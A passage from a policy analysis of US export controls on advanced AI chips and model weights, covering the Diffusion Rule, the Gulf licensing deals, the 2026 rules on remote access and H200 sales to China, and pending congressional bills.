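BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training used more than 10²⁶ operations (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). A developer could send these weights to companies from allied countries if the companies stored them securely. BIS would normally refuse licences for users headquartered anywhere else.

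The control exempted weights that a developer had published. It was also designed to cover fewer closed models as open models improved. If the best published model became as capable as a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, BIS would stop controlling closed models trained with fewer operations, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download an equally capable model.

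Approved data centres would also need permission to train a controlled model outside the allied countries, or for a company from outside them. They could still run such models for customers there, and could fine-tune them using up to a quarter as many operations as the original training.

### The arguments for and against the rule

The government mainly argued that the same chips can do great good or great harm depending on who has them. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also expected large economic and social benefits if "validated entities operating under secure conditions" had the technology. BIS thought publishing limits three years ahead would give industry some predictability.

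The rule also offered to double a country's cap if it tightened its own controls. This would have given foreign governments a reason to help catch smugglers, which an outright ban does not.

Nvidia called the rule overreach and said it would weaken American leadership. Microsoft, which stood to gain from the approval scheme, still asked the Trump administration to drop the caps. It argued that countries such as Poland, India and the UAE would doubt they could rely on American suppliers and would turn to China. The European Commission objected that BIS had split the EU by placing ten member states among the 18 allies and the other 17 under caps.

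The European complaint is hard to answer. Companies and goods move freely within the EU, and the published text does not explain why Spain but not Portugal was safe enough for unlimited chips. The warning about China was weaker, at least in the short run. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. A country that refused America's terms would have struggled to find a comparable supply. The warning is stronger over ten years, because foreign demand would help Chinese chipmakers grow.

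In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". As a result, nobody knows whether data centre owners would have accepted the security terms, or whether governments would have changed their policies to get a higher cap.

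### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

BIS could still bargain with the Gulf states, because an older rule had required licences for advanced chips going there since October 2023. The Biden administration had already used this leverage on G42, the UAE's leading AI company, which had worked closely with Chinese firms. Under American pressure, G42 sold its Chinese investments and began removing Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under security assurances that the US and UAE governments supported. G42 had little other reason to remove working equipment, so the prospect of American chips and partners probably caused the change. This is the clearest case so far of chip access changing a foreign company's behaviour.

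During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of chips to forbidden users. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE.

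The UAE had already pledged in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion in May and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. These figures are poor evidence of how much the two countries valued the chips, because both had other reasons to promise investment, including arms sales and good relations with Trump, and governments seldom carry out pledges of this size in full.

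The government licensed far fewer chips at first than the announcements suggested:

- Microsoft said in November 2025 that recent licences let it ship chips equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE. That is about 19,000 H100s.
- Later that month, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each.

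G42 and Humain could each buy 35,000 GB300s, which have the total processing performance of over 70,000 H100s. Each allowance was larger than the Diffusion Rule's default cap for a whole country, but only about a third of the number of chips G42 was reportedly going to get every year.

Commerce said that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether they are as demanding as those in the Diffusion Rule. Negotiating case by case let officials fit the terms to each buyer and ask for things unrelated to security. A Gulf-financed data centre in Texas doesn't help keep chips in Abu Dhabi out of Chinese hands, and an official eager to announce the investment may be less willing to delay a licence over a security problem.

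### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could legally get around the chip controls by renting the chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a company in China that could not legally buy them. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that such data centres could serve. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating it.

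A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this route. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations says no previous BIS rule had come from outside the bureau.

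The first part of the rule covers data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anyone who knowingly supplies chips to such a data centre needs a licence if the data centre provides these customers with more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says officials will decide applications case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

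The threshold is low compared with what the largest models need. With 760 H100s, a company would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but it could train a biology model like Evo 2 in about two and a half months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training one large model but workable for running many copies of a finished one.

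The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. It also applies only to chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre.

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS, which Stan says they must do monthly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep expanding there while their local competitors wait for licences. American companies may be easier for BIS to supervise, but the exemption gives them a large commercial advantage. A Singaporean operator gets no automatic credit for excellent security, whereas the Diffusion Rule at least specified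 what such a company had to do to be approved.

BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put companies on the Entity List, which cuts them off from most American technology. A Malaysian official who ignores a smuggler could therefore put the country's other exports at risk.

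Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, so it has a great deal to lose, and within two days its government said that data centres must comply (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Singapore said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to give its companies "trusted access", Garekar reports. Its government also said it does not condone companies that use their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026)). These statements show that both governments take the threat seriously, but not that any data centre has dropped a Chinese customer.

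Checking compliance will be difficult. A signal test can reveal that a chip has moved, but a rented chip stays in place, so BIS needs to know who is using it. The customer may be a shell company with a Chinese owner several steps removed. The rule requires data centres and chip sellers to investigate who the users are, but an operator whose best customers are Chinese has little incentive to do so thoroughly. BIS has few officers abroad and depends on local authorities. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators did little to help its inquiries, despite repeated requests.

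### Protecting chips and testing models

Security conditions protect a model from theft, but they do not restrict what its developer does with it. Suppose a company in an allied country trained a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under the Diffusion Rule, the company would have had to guard the weights closely if it wanted to keep them private. But it could have skipped every safety test and published the weights online, because the rule specified that none of its security terms prevented "intentional publication".

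The rule made approved data centres responsible for preventing certain uses of their chips, such as weapons development, censorship and unlawful surveillance. This was the closest it came to a condition on models, but the term covered how customers used computing power and did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The November 2026 rule has no published testing requirement either. In its announcements about the Gulf licences, the Commerce Department mentioned only security and reporting. US law keeps the details of individual licences confidential, so an unpublished testing term is possible, but there is no sign of one.

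BIS could try to add such a term, since it already justifies its controls by the harm that advanced models could do. The cost would be small compared with the value of the chips. At an illustrative $40,000 a chip, an order of 35,000 chips would cost $1.4 billion, and even $5 million of safety testing would add less than 0.4% to that.

But the buyer of the chips often doesn't own the models that run on them. A data centre company would have to put the testing requirement into its contracts with customers, much as states must copy Condition 50 into their contracts with broadband companies. The most important developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, need no export licence to train a model in Texas, so BIS could reach them only through their data centres abroad. If the terms there were much stricter than at home, they could train at home and use the foreign sites only to serve customers.

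### Why courts rarely review export controls

The states that beat the transport department's immigration condition relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but that argument is not available against BIS. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from most of the APA, including the parts that require agencies to consult the public first and that let courts overturn arbitrary decisions. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS cited the 2018 law when it issued the November 2026 rule without advance notice. The rule already applies, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

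A company can still argue that BIS plainly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument rarely works. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made that argument after BIS put the company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in 2022. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security, as the same court showed in the Anthropic case.

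Free speech is the most likely exception. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption code. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. Conditions on chip sales do not raise this problem, but a licence requirement for publishing model weights might face a similar challenge. A judge could still decide that billions of numbers are less expressive than code that people can read.

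The same freedom from review makes export conditions easy to remove. BIS halted the Diffusion Rule with an announcement, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, during which, Morrison Foerster notes, companies could not be sure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule repealed most of it, including the control on model weights, again without first consulting the public. BIS can also change or revoke an individual licence without notice. The next administration could halt or repeal the November rule in the same way, and the agreements with the Gulf states are not treaties, so they would not bind it. Only Congress could make the conditions harder to undo, and it is considering several bills on chip exports.

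Loosening a control has more lasting effects than tightening one. A later president can stop new shipments to a country but would find it very hard to get back the chips already there. The strongest remaining threat would be to withhold replacements, which works only while the buyer cannot get good enough chips elsewhere. The Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to China, the main target of the controls, has the same drawback.

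## Chip sales to China on conditions

For years the United States refused to let China buy its best AI chips. In 2025 the Trump administration began allowing sales on conditions, including a payment to the US government. It started with a weak Nvidia chip, the H20, and extended the approach to the much more powerful H200 in January 2026. Only about 20,000 H200s are known to have reached China by August, a small fraction of the number the US allows, mainly because the Chinese government held back imports. Congress is now deciding whether to write some of the conditions into law.

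### From a near-ban to a share of the revenue

BIS first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia kept designing versions that fell just inside the limits, including the H20, and BIS kept tightening the rules. The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,400, against 15,800 for the H200, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders.

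Officials promised licences in July after Nvidia lobbied for them. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chip sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

The arrangement can't have raised much. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

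On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if 25% of the revenue went to the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. Before then, officials refused licences by default. They now judge each application on its merits if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

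| Condition | What it requires | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ceilings | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Exporter and US laboratory |
| Volume cap | China and Macau get at most half as much computing power, in each chip, as US customers have received | Exporter |
| US supply | No delay to American orders and no factory capacity taken from them | Exporter |
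| Forbidden users | No military, weapons or blacklisted users, in person or online | Exporter |
| Customer screening | Procedures for checking who uses the chips, and physical security | Chinese buyer, through the exporter |
| Remote access | A list of remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran | Chinese buyer, through the exporter |
| Laboratory test | A check of every shipment in the United States before export | US laboratory |

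BIS set the ceilings just above AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. A Blackwell chip exceeds both limits.

The laboratory picks a sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds are no higher than the exporter declared. This stops an exporter from sending a stronger chip labelled as a weaker one. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It does not test AI models, so a Chinese developer could still train a model on H200s and release it without testing it for any dangerous ability.

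One condition does concern models. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's permission to pass model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence. Read literally, this might stop Alibaba, which runs a cloud business and publishes open-weight models, from publishing a model trained on H200s. It is unclear whether publication counts as passing weights to a user. BIS would also struggle to prove which chips a company had used to train a model.

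### Whether the government can charge for a licence

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Southern states wanted this clause in 1787 because they depended on crop exports and feared that a Northern majority in Congress would tax them. The Supreme Court enforces it strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it unanimously struck down a harbour charge set at 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, because a charge based on value did not match the cost of the services exporters received. The H20 payment was set at 120 times that rate, and Nvidia received no service for it except permission to sell.

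The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a second obstacle. It bans fees in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

The government could argue that Nvidia agreed to pay and did not have to sell chips to China, but Nvidia had no other lawful way to make the sale, and courts are generally suspicious when the government asks someone to give up a constitutional protection in return for a permit. A better defence is that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so any shipped directly from there to China are arguably not exported from an American state. The fee ban would still apply, although the government might argue that a share of later sales is not a fee for an application.

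For the H200, the administration collected the money through an import tariff instead. Trump imposed the 25% tariff on 14 January, on both the H200 and the MI325X, under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. The BIS rule covers only chips that are exported from the United States after being tested in an American laboratory. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to China, and the importer pays the tariff when it enters the country. Chips for American data centres are exempt from the tariff.

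*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says the result is in effect a 25% export fee. It suggests that the laboratory visit may also be a way around the constitutional ban on export taxes. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but national security tariffs usually don't allow this. If refunds were allowed here, the government would keep almost nothing.

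A challenger could argue that a tariff charged only on chips that leave the country is in effect an export tax. The government would reply that the Constitution allows duties on imports and that courts have given presidents wide latitude under the 1962 law. The tariff is easier to defend than the 15% payment, which had no published legal basis.

No lawsuit over either arrangement is publicly known. Nvidia and AMD would have the clearest right to sue, but they have little reason to, because they keep most of the revenue from the sales and could lose their licences even if they won. Taxpayers and individual members of Congress usually cannot show the personal injury that federal courts require. A legally doubtful condition can therefore last a long time if the only people able to challenge it profit from the deal.

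### How many chips the rule allows

CNAS estimated that the volume cap would let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. It started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of another 97,000 H200s. CNAS assumed that 85% of this total went to American customers, which gives about 1.78 million, and then halved that figure.

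The cap is based on all sales of each chip since its release, and it should not rise much because American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips. But it applies to each type of chip separately, so if the administration also licensed the H100 and other older chips that meet the conditions, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

CNAS estimated China's own production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s. This figure averages two quite different forecasts, so the comparison is rough. At the speed assumed earlier for public supercomputers, 890,000 chips working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over three days.

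CNAS considered most of the safeguards almost unenforceable. A buyer in China can easily pass chips to somebody else, and a shell company can hide the recipient's identity. Researchers found in 2024 that Huawei had probably used another Chinese company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Customer screening depends on Chinese cloud companies reporting on their own customers, but Chinese law requires these companies to help the military and security services. The line between civilian and military users is also unclear. CNAS cites research which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

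It also looks hard for an exporter to certify honestly that its Chinese orders took nothing from American customers, because manufacturing capacity and memory are both scarce. The H200 uses the same factory process and packaging as Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. The main suppliers of the fast memory these chips need had already sold everything they would make in 2026.

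The administration argues that selling chips to China strengthens American technology. Officials have said that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also keep using Nvidia's software, and that the revenue pays for American research instead of Huawei's. In the January rule, BIS called the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". CNAS accepts that the American lead will still grow if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed. It worries more that chipmakers will use H200 sales as a precedent to ask for Blackwell sales.

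The argument about dependence works only if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent, and so far the government mostly has not. CNAS's objections do not cover this weakness.

### Licences granted and chips delivered

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that by July a unit of the telecoms company ZTE was among those approved to buy advanced chips. That month, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far".

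ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200 chips each, according to a *Financial Times* report that Reuters summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. No later count of deliveries appears to be public.

| | H200s or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Most that China could buy under the cap, by CNAS's estimate | 890,000 |
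| US clearance for ByteDance and Tencent together | Up to 200,000 |
| Known deliveries by mid-August 2026 | About 20,000 |

Known deliveries came to about 2% of what the cap allows. A company with 10,000 H200s would need over nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

China's restrictions explain most of the shortfall. In January, Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. By August it was approving imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The government wanted companies to keep most of their American chips outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers at home. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported at the end of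 August that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China.

The two governments' rules leave few places to put the chips. China wants them outside the mainland, but the American rule keeps the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries such as Malaysia. Hong Kong fits both governments' rules because it is a separate customs territory from the mainland and American export law treats it as part of China. Chinese regulators have told companies that they can ship the chips there.

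At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, a 25% tariff on 20,000 H200s would raise $150 million. If China bought everything the cap allows, the tariff would raise about $6.7 billion. That gives the US government a financial reason to approve more sales, which could conflict with its duty to refuse unsafe ones. There is no direct evidence that this incentive has influenced a licence decision.

None of this shows that the American conditions work. Few chips have gone to China, mainly because of the Chinese government's own policy, which it could relax at any time. The volume cap is still untested because deliveries are far below it.

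### Diversion and smuggling

Licensed H200s could end up with forbidden users inside China, or smugglers could bring in unlicensed chips. No public estimate of how many licensed chips reach forbidden users seems to exist, and there has been little to measure because deliveries have been few and recent.

CNAS estimated in a 2025 report that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders learn only of the smuggling that gets caught. But the middle estimate is seven times the number of H200s known to have arrived legally by August 2026. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

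Legal sales may take some business from smugglers, since licensed buyers get repairs and technical support. But legal sales don't reduce demand for smuggled Blackwell chips, which are more powerful and still banned.

Screening also depends on the government keeping its blacklists up to date. Otherwise, an exporter can screen a customer carefully and still sell to a company that the government considers dangerous. The January rule shuts out companies on the Entity List, but at the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company since October. That was the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list. According to AsiaOne, the department had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security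 risks, because the administration wanted to avoid tension with China.

A ZTE unit won approval even though ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. The next year the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and banned it from buying American parts. Trump then lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new monitoring. ZTE might reasonably expect to negotiate its way out of the penalty for another violation.

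Guidance from 31 May 2026 may have weakened the deterrent further. It concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which may have obtained Blackwell chips through a loophole. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, objected that the guidance let companies keep chips they had acquired through "smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report themselves. If they can keep the chips anyway, the loss after getting caught (*L* in the compliance model) is small.

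### Three bills for the 2027 defence act

Members of Congress want to add three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for over six decades, so members often attach measures that would be hard to pass alone.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in licensing decisions. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on 19 December 2025, eleven days after the H200 announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill's process to the one for arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing chips at least as capable as the H20 for an adversary, and lawmakers would have 30 days to try to block the sale. The president could veto their attempt, and Congress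 has never blocked an arms sale this way.

Republican Senator Jim Banks's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. For weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply, break the rules on who can use them or help unauthorised parties gain remote access. The department could not issue blanket approvals. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents the bill as codifying Trump's policy, a framing that may make it harder for the White House to oppose.

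The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a security mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software that checks a chip's location or periodic inspections of the building where the chip is supposed to be.

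In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, sensibly objects that scheduled inspections give owners time to move or replace chips beforehand. Rehman also notes that the first version of the bill allowed 180 days rather than a year. Under the text a House committee passed in March, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. That text required a rule on reporting suspicious results, but under an amendment the House Rules Committee (2026) had published by June, the rule "may include" such a requirement.

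The act would help less with the H200s sold under licence, because it is designed to detect chips that go illegally to places like China, and the licensed chips are allowed to be there. A location check might show that one had moved to a military site, as CNAS hopes, but it would not identify a military user connecting over the internet. BIS has the same difficulty with the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad.

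The third bill, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If it worked, China would find it harder to replace the chips the United States withholds, and would have more reason to accept American conditions.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of the three bills was law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of each. Its vote on AI OVERWATCH in January was 42 to 2, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, reports that in July senators put all three into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. But Democrats voted that week against starting debate on the defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost.

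The House passed its defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Senate still seems to have had only a committee version in mid-October, as that is the version Cooper and Burke (2026) compare with the House bill in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Congress was due to settle the final text in December. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

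A similar measure failed at this stage a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that White House officials were pressing lawmakers to keep it out of the final defence bill, and The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025) confirmed that negotiators left it out. Banks says the Act's main ideas went into the January rule instead. Congress may therefore have influenced the conditions even though the Act never became law, but the administration can withdraw the rule.

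### How a statute would change durability

BIS wrote the January rule without asking for public comment and could rewrite it the same way. In May 2025, it dropped the Diffusion Rule's conditions with an announcement. CNAS notes that the administration could also approve exports above the cap. If Congress put the certification requirement into law, a president would need a new act of Congress to drop it.

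The ban on the most advanced chips would be much less durable. If the 18-month ban began in December 2026, it would expire around June 2028, seven months before Trump's term ends. The next president would inherit only whatever rules BIS had in force by then.

A statute would not guarantee enforcement either. The 2018 export control law exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review. Unless Congress changed that, nobody could easily sue over a careless certification, and Congress would have to rely on hearings and its control of the department's budget. Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees, but it could not authorise a true export tax, because the Constitution forbids it to impose one.
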